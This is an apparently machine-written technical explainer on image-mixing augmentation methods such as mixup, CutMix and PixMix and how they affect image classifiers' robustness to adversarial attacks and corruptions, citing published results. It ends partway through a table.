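# Mixing training images with distractor or generated images to make classifiers robust

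## Adversarial examples and the idea of mixing training images

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Image mixing methods combine a training picture with a second image, the mixing partner, and train the network on the result. The partner may be another training picture, an unrelated pattern such as a fractal, or the output of a generative model (a network that produces new images). Some methods choose the partner at random, while others search for the combination that the current network gets wrong. These methods aim to make the classifier depend less on backgrounds, textures and other cues that work on the training pictures but easily fail on others.

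Researchers mostly test such methods on a few public datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Since every pixel has a red, green and blue value, a CIFAR-10 picture is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Training on the average loss

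Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a given image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, so as to make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

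minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. Statisticians call this method empirical risk minimisation. It achieves high clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, report 95.2% for a wide network on CIFAR-10. But the average covers only the network's behaviour at the n training images, so the formula doesn't constrain its behaviour between those images or a short distance away from them. This limitation was the starting point for *mixup* (2017), the paper behind the best-known mixing method.

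An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each pixel value of MNIST test images by up to 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to a person. A network without any defence misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

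### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness with a linear score. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, giving w·x. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the largest possible increase comes from η = ε · sign(w): add ε wherever the weight is positive, subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel value then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

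ε × (mean absolute weight) × (number of pixel values)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score can move by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 on average, but together they could push a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of its score to the wrong answer on any image whose score is within 0.96 of zero. The effect grows with image size. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size the score would move by about 47.

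Direction matters far more than size here. If the same 3,072 changes had random signs, they would largely cancel. With every weight at a magnitude of 0.01, the score would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less than in the worst case. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise of a given strength and still fail on a perturbation of the same strength chosen to fool it.

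Neural networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. They cited the success of linear attacks, which need little computation, as evidence. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes two other explanations. It recounts an older view of adversarial examples as rare, isolated pockets, which lost support when researchers found that they fill dense regions. It also describes a later view that attributes them to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in the data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. The linear and feature explanations could both be correct.

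### What counts as an attack

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid images within distance ε of the original. A norm-bounded attack searches that set for a misclassified image.

The distance is usually measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 defences at L-infinity limits around 8/255 and at an L2 limit of 0.5. A change can satisfy either limit and exceed the other. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by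 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, above the 0.5 limit, while moving one value by 0.4 satisfies the L2 limit but exceeds the L-infinity limit more than twelvefold.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under an attack of a stated type and size. Corruption robustness is accuracy on images with damage that isn't designed to fool the classifier, such as blur, noise or fog. Standard test sets apply 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. The two measures can differ greatly in ordinary networks. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 73.6% accuracy on corrupted images, while conventional training gave a robust accuracy of 8.7% under a 20-step gradient attack with an L-infinity limit of only 2/255.

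### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, that is, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier this is the most damaging change that the L-infinity limit permits. For a curved loss surface it is a rough guess. Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on the guess by taking many smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

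xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step takes the image outside the permitted set, the projection returns it to the nearest point inside. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel value. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit, and an attacker can run it several times from different starting points.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist L-infinity changes of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at that limit fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% against FGSM to 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. An attack can show that an image is vulnerable by finding a misclassified neighbour, but a failed search does not show that no such neighbour exists. Robust accuracy measured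 with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and weaker attacks overestimate it more.

Running PGD for more steps does not fix all of its weaknesses. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but drives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD without a direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look robust although misclassified images exist nearby. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that rescaling cannot affect. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square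 Attack, uses random search on the output scores instead of gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. The largest gap on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 was for a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The cross-entropy attack alone would have left that model at 69.62%, so a tester who relied on it would have wrongly confirmed the reported accuracy. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

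AutoAttack has since become the standard test of robustness. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard used it to rank more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed the best known robust accuracy beside its result. The second figure is needed because an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, may find errors that all four of AutoAttack's fixed components miss. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test.

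### Adversarial training

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues replaced the average loss by the average of the worst loss that the attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and labels, and S is the set of allowed changes δ. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. If the inner maximum were exact and the final loss close to zero, no change in S could cause an error. PGD only approximates that maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. This makes it less likely that PGD failed to find a much worse perturbation, at least one that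 a gradient-based search could reach.

Using FGSM for the inner step takes less compute, but it can fail completely at larger perturbation limits. Mądry and colleagues saw networks overfit to the narrow set of images that FGSM generates and show no robustness to PGD. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, still treats this "catastrophic overfitting" as the obstacle to one-step adversarial training and attributes it to shortcuts that bypass genuine robustness.

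### Three meanings of "unseen"

Claims that a method protects against unseen attacks need some care, because the phrase covers three situations.

Some tests apply a norm-bounded attack to a network that was trained without attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues ran such a test, with a bound of 2/255, on a network trained on images mixed with fractals. Any robustness to the attack would be a by-product of the mixing, since the training involved no adversary.

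A network may also be trained on one attack and tested on a stronger or different one, as when FGSM-trained networks collapse under PGD. The test may also use a different distance measure or limit. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against L-infinity changes of 0.3. It kept quite good accuracy under PGD with an L2 limit as large as 4.5, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the L-infinity limit rose slightly above 0.3.

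The broadest definition of an adversarial example has no norm limit, so it includes partial overlays, lighting changes and naturally hard photographs. Overlays and lighting changes can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts without changing what the picture shows. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with faces, where make-up or skin tone should not affect whether a classifier detects a smile. Robustness within a small L-infinity ball does not guarantee robustness to such changes. Adversarial training may not help with ordinary image corruption either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Yin and colleagues that it can substantially reduce robustness to some corruptions.

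### The choices behind a mixing method

Surveys tend to group mixing methods by how they combine pixels. Naveed, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Survey: Image Mixing and Deleting for Data Augmentation*, separate methods that paste regions from methods that blend whole images, and Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, make a similar distinction. For robustness, it matters at least as much which image is mixed in, what label the mixture gets, and whether the mixture is chosen at random or by searching for the worst case.

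The image mixed into a training image determines what the network must learn to handle. Another training image adds features of a competing class. A distractor image, which carries no information about the label, adds edges and textures that the network must learn to discount. A generative model can supply changes that resemble real variation between photographs.

Mixed images can be labeled in two ways. Label-mixing gives the new image a weighted blend of the two source labels, and label-keeping retains the label of the original training image. Label-mixing changes what the classifier is trained to predict, as *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows with a small example. The data have only two inputs, −1 and 1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. When the two inputs are mixed, the expected label rises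 in a straight line between them, so it is 0.625 at an input of 0.5. A logistic curve that fits both original points exactly gives 0.634 there. The gap is small, but it means that the solution with the lowest average loss on the original data is no longer the best one once the mixtures are included.

The clearest early evidence on whether to train with random or worst-case changes comes from an experiment with noise instead of images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on pictures with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, hardly better than the 89.4% for an undefended network. Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 cut the error to 17.9%. FGSM is a weak attack, so that figure overstates how well adversarial training works, but random noise failed even against this attack. Whether mixing in a randomly chosen image works better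 than random noise is an open question at this point, since a fractal or a second photograph has far more structure than independent changes to each pixel.

Four methods illustrate how the choices combine.

| Method | Mixing partner | Label | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | Another training image, blended over the whole picture | Weighted blend of both labels | Random |
| CutMix | Another training image, pasted in as a patch | Blend in proportion to area | Random |
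| PixMix | Fractals and similar distractor images, or altered copies of the same picture | Original label kept | Random |
| AdvMix | Style code in a generative model | Original label kept | Worst-case |

Gowal and colleagues also trained RandMix, a version of AdvMix that picks the style code at random, so the two differ only in how the code is chosen. Mixup and PixMix differ in both the kind of image they mix in and how they label the result, so a difference in robust accuracy between them is not enough to tell which of these caused it.

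## Mixing two training images together with their labels

### Mixup

Mixup takes two training images at random and averages them pixel by pixel, then averages their labels with the same weights. A label here is a list of class probabilities, so in a problem with only cats and dogs, "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). The new training example is

x̃ = λ·xᵢ + (1 − λ)·xⱼ

ỹ = λ·yᵢ + (1 − λ)·yⱼ

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The published code draws one λ for each batch and mixes the batch with a shuffled copy of itself, which adds almost no computation.

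Mixup draws the mixing weight from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how strongly the images mix. As α approaches 0, nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1, so mixup approaches ordinary training. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the blends give one image a weight of 0.9 or more. At α = 1, every weight is equally likely, and at α = 8, nine in ten blends have a weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

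The best value of α depends on the data. In the *mixup* experiments, values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved ImageNet classifiers, while large values made them underfit, so that they fitted even the training data poorly. Strong mixing was more useful when many labels were wrong. When half of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup at α = 32. Blending three or more images brought no further gain. Blending only images of the same class did not produce the gains of mixup, so the benefit seems to depend on mixing images from different classes.

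Averaging the labels of two mixed images raises the loss for confident predictions. If a blend has the label (0.7, 0.3), the cross-entropy loss, −Σ yₖ log pₖ, weights each class's log probability by its share of the label. Predicting (0.7, 0.3) gives a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for this label. Predicting (0.9, 0.1) gives −0.7·log 0.9 − 0.3·log 0.1 = 0.76, and predicting (0.99, 0.01) gives 1.39. With the ordinary label (1, 0), the more confident prediction has the lower loss, 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 on the correct class compared with 0.36 for a probability of 0.7.

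The loss stays low only if the network's output changes gradually as one image fades into the other. The same is true of the two-input example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. At the solution that ordinary training finds, the gradient of the mixup loss with respect to the slope of the logistic curve is positive, so training on mixtures makes the curve flatter. *mixup* reports a similar effect in CIFAR-10 networks. At points between training images, the mixup-trained network had smaller input gradients and less often predicted a class that belonged to neither source image.

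Averaging the labels also keeps the minimum loss above zero. For two images of different classes and α = 1, the lowest achievable loss averages 0.5. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that a network with enough capacity is near its optimum only when the mixup loss approaches its minimum. However, training for that long may be unwise. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), test performance on many datasets starts to fall after a large number of epochs (passes through the training data). The survey cites a theoretical explanation that mixing adds noise to the labels, which the network fits after it has fit the clean patterns.

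### CutMix and the choice of patch

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that blended images look unnatural and are ambiguous at every point. They pasted a rectangle from one image into another instead. Their starting point was Cutout, an older method that blanks out a square of the training image so that the network has to use the rest of the object. Cutout wastes the blanked pixels, and CutMix fills them with part of a second image:

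x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

M is a mask with one entry per pixel, 1 where the mixture uses image A and 0 where it uses image B. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The program draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1, then cuts a box with sides W√(1 − λ) and H√(1 − λ) from image A, which has width W and height H, and fills it with pixels from image B. The box covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. For λ = 0.75 and a 224 by 224 image, each side of the box is 224 × √0.25 = 112 pixels. The box contains 12,544 of the 50,176 pixels, so the label is 0.75 for A's class and 0.25 for B's class.

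Labels mixed in proportion to patch area can misrepresent what an image shows. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) describes a dog picture with 20% of its area covered by a patch from a cat picture. If the patch contains only background, the label is still 80% dog and 20% cat, even though no part of the cat is visible. Training on such examples could teach the network to treat the background as evidence for "cat", which is the kind of cue that image mixing should discourage.

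SaliencyMix tries to avoid this error by choosing where to cut the patch. It computes a saliency map of the source image, a greyscale picture that is bright where an object stands out from its surroundings. It then cuts a patch centred, where possible, on the brightest pixel and pastes it into the target image. The patch is more likely to show part of the source object, but it can still cover the target's object. The labels are also still weighted by area, so a small patch with the cat's whole face gets the same weight as an equally small patch of fur.

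The correction matters less when the training recipe includes other augmentation. Uddin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Without other augmentation, SaliencyMix reached a clean accuracy of 71.3% and CutMix reached 65.6%. With traditional augmentation, the figures were 80.7% and 80.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Mislabelled background patches therefore probably do little harm to clean accuracy in a well-tuned training recipe.

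PuzzleMix optimises the mixture itself. Uddin and colleagues describe it as searching jointly for a mask that reveals the most salient parts of both images and a plan that moves image content to make the revealed parts as salient as possible. Obtaining the saliency of each input roughly doubles the computation. In *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, Park, Yun and Chun (2022) measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, and found 79.38% for PuzzleMix and 78.66% for CutMix. Alternating at random between mixup and CutMix reached 79.25% without any saliency computation.

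### From blended images to a gradient penalty

In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) derived a result suggesting that mixup gives some protection against small attacks. They considered a two-class classifier with a single score f(x). The label y is 0 or 1, the predicted probability of class 1 is g = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is log(1 + e^f) − y·f.

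The mixed label can be removed because the loss is linear in y. The loss on a label of 0.7, for example, is 0.7 times the loss for class 1 plus 0.3 times the loss for class 0. The average loss is therefore the same if the program keeps one of the two original labels, choosing the first with probability λ. The image whose label is kept tends to have the larger weight. Zhang and colleagues can therefore rewrite every mixture as a training image x with its own label, blended with a random training image r, where the weight λ of x now follows Beta(α + 1, α). The average weight of r falls from 1/2 to α/(2α + 1), which is 1/3 for α = 1 and 1/7 for α = 0.2. On average, mixup has the same loss as a method that keeps the original label and mixes in other training images at reduced strength.

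The blended image is x + (1 − λ)(r − x), so the mixing amounts to a perturbation of x in the direction of another training image. Zhang and colleagues expand the loss around x to second order in 1 − λ:

mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

R₁ = E[1 − λ] · mean of (g − y) · ∇f·(r − x)

R₂ = ½ · E[(1 − λ)²] · mean of g(1 − g) · (∇f·(r − x))²

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. R₂ penalises large gradients, especially along directions in which the training images differ. R₃ contains the second derivatives of f. These are zero almost everywhere in a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

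An attack with an L2 limit of η has a similar expansion. To first order, the most damaging perturbation points along the gradient, which gives

attack loss ≈ ordinary loss + η · |g − y| · ‖∇f‖ + ½η² · g(1 − g) · ‖∇f‖²

Both expressions add a term in the size of the gradient and a term in its square. If the training data are centred, so that r averages to zero, and the network classifies every training image correctly, R₁ equals the first-order attack term for

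η = E[1 − λ] · ‖x‖ · |cos(∇f, x)|

where the last factor is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image. R₂ is at least as large as the second-order attack term for the same η. The approximate mixup loss is therefore an upper bound on the approximate attack loss at this radius, and a low mixup loss implies a low loss under perturbations that small. The published theorem replaces ‖x‖ by a lower bound that holds for all training images, which makes the radius somewhat smaller.

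### Why the bound does not cover the usual test sizes

The argument assumes two classes with the logistic loss, centred data, and a network that already classifies every training image correctly. It also requires f(x) = ∇f·x, which holds for ReLU and max-pooling networks only if they have no bias terms. Both sides of the inequality are second-order approximations. Zhang and colleagues found that the exact and approximate mixup losses were close on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in a plane, but this is weak evidence about networks that take thousands of pixel values.

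Even if every assumption holds, the radius may be very small. For a linear classifier, ‖x‖ · |cos(∇f, x)| is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. The theorem covers at most α/(2α + 1) of that distance, which is always less than half, so no perturbation within the radius could change a linear classifier's decision. The theorem limits the loss within the classifier's existing margin but doesn't guarantee a minimum margin.

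A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 illustrates the gap. Suppose the centred pixel values have a typical size of 0.25. An image then has an L2 norm of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, and the radius for α = 1 is 4.6 times the cosine. To cover every L-infinity change of 8/255, the radius must be at least 1.74, which requires a cosine of about 0.38. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can raise the cosine. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 100 artificial data points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.061, and several points exceeded 0.8. They did not report cosines for image classifiers. The radius depends on the trained network, so nobody can know it before training.

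The expansion also uses only the gradient at the training image. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, but its gradient jumps at the borders between them. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 may cross many of these borders, and a multi-step attack such as PGD can exploit gradients there that a penalty at the training image does not limit. Zhang and colleagues limited their conclusion to small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones such as FGSM. They left open whether mixup combined with adversarial training could withstand PGD.

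### How the penalty differs between mixup and CutMix

Park and colleagues extended the derivation to any method that combines two images through a random mask. The first-order term is the same for all of them. In the second-order terms, each pair of pixels j and k has a coefficient

aⱼₖ = E[(1 − Mⱼ)(1 − Mₖ)]

which multiplies the product of the gradients at the two pixels. Mixup uses the same mask value λ everywhere, so every pair gets (1 − λ)². In CutMix, 1 − M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, so the coefficient is the probability that both pixels fall inside the patch.

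For λ = 0.75 and a 224 by 224 image, mixup gives every pair of pixels a coefficient of 0.25² = 0.0625. Under CutMix, two neighbouring pixels are almost always both inside or both outside the patch, so their average coefficient is close to 0.25, four times as large. Two pixels more than 112 columns apart can never both be in the patch, so their coefficient is zero. CutMix therefore mostly regularises the joint effect of nearby pixels, while mixup regularises all pairs equally, regardless of distance. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that the products of gradients at nearby pixels were small after CutMix training on 64 by 64 ImageNet images.

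They also tested whether this difference affects accuracy, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the training crops covered 80% to 100% of each picture, objects appeared small, which should make short-range detail more important. CutMix reached 64.4% in this test, against 58.3% for mixup. With crops of 25% to 40%, objects filled the frame, and mixup reached 67.7%, against 67.0% for CutMix. A lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence that mixup is better for large objects, but CutMix's six-point advantage disappeared. Park and colleagues concluded that no mixing strategy is best for every dataset and task.

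Park and colleagues also proved a robustness theorem like the one for mixup, again for the logistic loss, ReLU networks and an approximate loss. The bound does not cover larger attacks when extended to CutMix. They assumed that masks do not depend on the images, and left methods that choose the mask based on the images, such as PuzzleMix, to future work.

### Manifold intrusion

Averaging labels makes sense only if the mixed image does not look like a real image of something else. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, found that this condition can fail on handwritten digits. An equal blend of a "1" and a "5" can look like an "8", yet mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". Guo et al. call this manifold intrusion because the blend lands on the data manifold, the set of all valid images, each with one correct label.

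If a blend of two images is itself a valid image, its correct label puts all the probability on one class. Mixup splits the probability between two classes, so no function can match both labels. Suppose the same picture appears equally often as a real "8" and as an equal blend of "1" and "5". The prediction with the lowest average loss is then 50% "8", 25% "1" and 25% "5", so the network can never become confident that the picture is an "8". Guo and colleagues describe this as underfitting, caused by mixtures that contradict the original data.

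Exact collisions are probably rare in photographs. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives the best possible classifier for the mixup loss and constructs a dataset on which that classifier fails to minimise the ordinary training error. It also proves that mixup does minimise that error under mild conditions on the data. Near-collisions could still blur the boundary around real images of the third class, and the proof does not measure how often they occur.

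Guo and colleagues proposed AdaMixUp, which learns how to mix each pair of images. A network called the policy region generator takes two images and returns a narrow interval from which the program draws λ. Another network, the intrusion discriminator, learns to distinguish original images from blends and shares all but its last layer with the classifier. Training alternates between fitting the classifier to both originals and blends, and training the generator and discriminator so that blends remain distinguishable from originals.

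AdaMixUp had the highest clean accuracy on all eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tried, while mixup at its default setting did worse than ordinary training on four of them. The table gives the results for five of the eight, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48 | 99.43 | 99.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.47 | 95.76 | 96.48 |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training images | 92.32 | 92.12 | 93.15 |
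| CIFAR-100 | 74.40 | 78.86 | 79.03 |
| ImageNet, 100 by 100 pixel crops | 47.00 | 45.11 | 50.83 |

These results do not prove that intrusion caused mixup to perform worse. On MNIST, the gap between ordinary training and mixup is five images in 10,000. On ImageNet, mixup's default setting may have mixed too strongly, since large values of α led to underfitting there in the original experiments.

Removing the discriminator is a more direct test. It lowered AdaMixUp's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.03% to 75.25%, well below plain mixup. But the learned weights suggest that the discriminator may have improved training mainly by ruling out faint mixtures that resemble one of their sources, rather than by preventing a "1" and a "5" from forming an "8". On seven of the eight datasets, including MNIST, the intervals began on average between 0.48 and 0.51 and were no more than 0.035 wide, so AdaMixUp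 settled on nearly equal blends, which are the easiest to distinguish from either source image.

Other remedies change which images are mixed or where in the network the mixing happens. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) favours mixing images that lie close together, since a short line between two examples is less likely to cross a third class. SMOTE, an older technique that creates extra examples for rare classes, also interpolates between near neighbours, as Cao and colleagues note. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal representations at a randomly chosen layer instead of always blending pixels. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) rates its performance as comparable to or better than that of mixup and AdaMixUp. However, when Guo and colleagues moved AdaMixUp's blending to just before the final layer, clean accuracy on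 CIFAR-10 fell from 96.48% to 95.06%, and the discriminator could no longer reliably separate blends from originals.

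## Mixing in distractor images while keeping the label

Zhang and colleagues could rewrite mixup to keep one image's label, but the image mixed in still contains a real object. If a dog picture contains a faint cat and keeps the label "dog", the network has to discount features that identify cats elsewhere in the training data. A distractor image such as a fractal avoids this conflict because it belongs to none of the classes, so adding it should not change the correct label as long as the dog remains visible.

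### How PixMix builds a training image

PixMix is the best-known method of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 14,230 fractals from curated collections on the art website DeviantArt. They added 4,700 feature visualisations from the early layers of several networks. A feature visualisation is a synthetic picture optimised to make a particular neuron in a trained network respond strongly.

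Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures such as fractals for their structure. Random noise is hard to describe exactly but has little organisation, while a fractal repeats patterns at many scales. They argued that earlier augmentation methods made training images more varied or more random, but rarely added this kind of structural complexity.

Their simplified published code builds each training image as follows:

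1. Start with the original picture. With probability one half, first apply a standard alteration such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Choose the number of mixing rounds at random from 0 to k, where k is usually 4.
3. In each round, choose a mixing partner. It is either a freshly altered copy of the original picture or a picture from the mixing set, with equal probability.
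4. Combine the partner with the current image, either by addition or by multiplication, again with equal probability.
5. Train on the result with the original label.

With k = 4, a training image goes through two rounds of mixing on average. One image in ten is left unchanged, and about 39% contain no fractal or feature visualisation, because there were no rounds or every round used an altered copy of the image.

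In their basic form, the two mixing operations on a pixel value x and a partner value m are

addition: x′ = a·x + b·m

multiplication: x′ = xᵃ · mᵇ

The program draws a and b independently from Beta distributions, so unlike mixup weights, they need not sum to 1. Suppose x = 0.6, m = 0.9, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. Addition gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.75, and multiplication gives 0.6^0.8 × 0.9^0.3 = 0.64. If the fractal is nearly black there (m = 0.05), addition gives 0.50 and multiplication gives 0.27. Multiplication therefore transfers the fractal's dark parts much more strongly. With these weights, two white pixels would add up to 1.1, so the program also clips values to the permitted range.

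These changes are large compared with those in a norm-bounded attack. Moving a pixel value from 0.6 to 0.75 is about 19 times the change that an L-infinity limit of 2/255 allows. The larger change does not necessarily do more damage, because an attack is computed from the network's gradient and the fractal's pattern is not.

### Large gains on corrupted images, small gains under attack

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet for 100 epochs on each CIFAR dataset. They tested it on clean images, on the 15 standard corruptions, and under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

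| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 73.6 | 8.7 | 78.7 | 50.0 | 3.2 |
| Cutout | 96.4 | 74.1 | 4.0 | 80.1 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| mixup | 95.8 | 79.0 | 6.7 | 78.9 | 52.0 | 2.6 |
| CutMix | 96.0 | 73.5 | 7.9 | 79.7 | 48.5 | 3.0 |
| AugMix, without its consistency loss | 95.7 | 87.6 | 13.2 | 79.4 | 64.6 | 4.4 |
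| PixMix | 95.8 | 90.5 | 17.9 | 79.7 | 69.5 | 7.1 |

On CIFAR-100, PixMix reduced the error on corrupted images from 50.0% to 30.5%, but the error under PGD only from 96.8% to 92.9%. (A summary table in the paper gives the PGD baseline as 96.5%, but the 3.9-point change listed beside it matches 96.8%.) On CIFAR-10, the PGD error fell from 91.3% to 82.1%. Accuracy under PGD roughly doubled on both datasets but stayed below 20%, even though the attack's limit of 2/255 was only a quarter of the 8/255 common in tests of adversarial training.

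Mixup and CutMix did slightly worse than ordinary training under this attack, so any gradient penalty from mixing labels gave no measurable protection at this size.

On ImageNet, every method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested fell to zero accuracy under PGD at 2/255, but PixMix improved other measures. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, for 90 epochs. Clean accuracy was 77.4% with PixMix, up from 76.1% with ordinary augmentation, and mean corruption error fell from 78.2 to 65.8. On ImageNet, this measure divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, so a score of 100 means the network does as badly as AlexNet.

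The gains depended strongly on the kind of corruption. The error fell from 78 to 53 for Gaussian noise and from 75 to 53 for reduced contrast, but only from 90 to 88 for blur that imitates frosted glass and from 88 to 85 for elastic distortion. On a second benchmark with other corruptions, including artificial patterns, PixMix reduced the error from 86% to 48% on images overlaid with concentric waves, but only from 48% to 44% on refracted images. A plausible explanation is that PixMix trains the network to recognize objects despite added patterns, which helps less when the corruption blurs or bends the object itself.

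PixMix also made predictions more stable and confidence more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the chance that the predicted class changed between adjacent frames of a gradually altered image fell from 10.7% to 5.7%. On corrupted images, the typical gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 31.2 to 8.1 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the network's confidence better separated ordinary images from unrelated ones. The score for this, on which guessing gets 50%, rose from 77.7% to 89.3%.

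### Does the mixing picture matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the PixMix procedure but replaced the collection of pictures it mixes in. They used CIFAR-100 and the same attack, 20-step PGD at 2/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Mixing set | Clean | Corrupted | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping random squares ("dead leaves") | 78.7 | 63.8 | 5.9 |
| Random images with natural colour and frequency statistics | 79.3 | 63.9 | 5.6 |
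| Output of an untrained-style image generator (StyleGAN, oriented) | 79.6 | 62.7 | 3.0 |
| FractalDB, black-and-white fractals | 79.7 | 66.1 | 1.8 |
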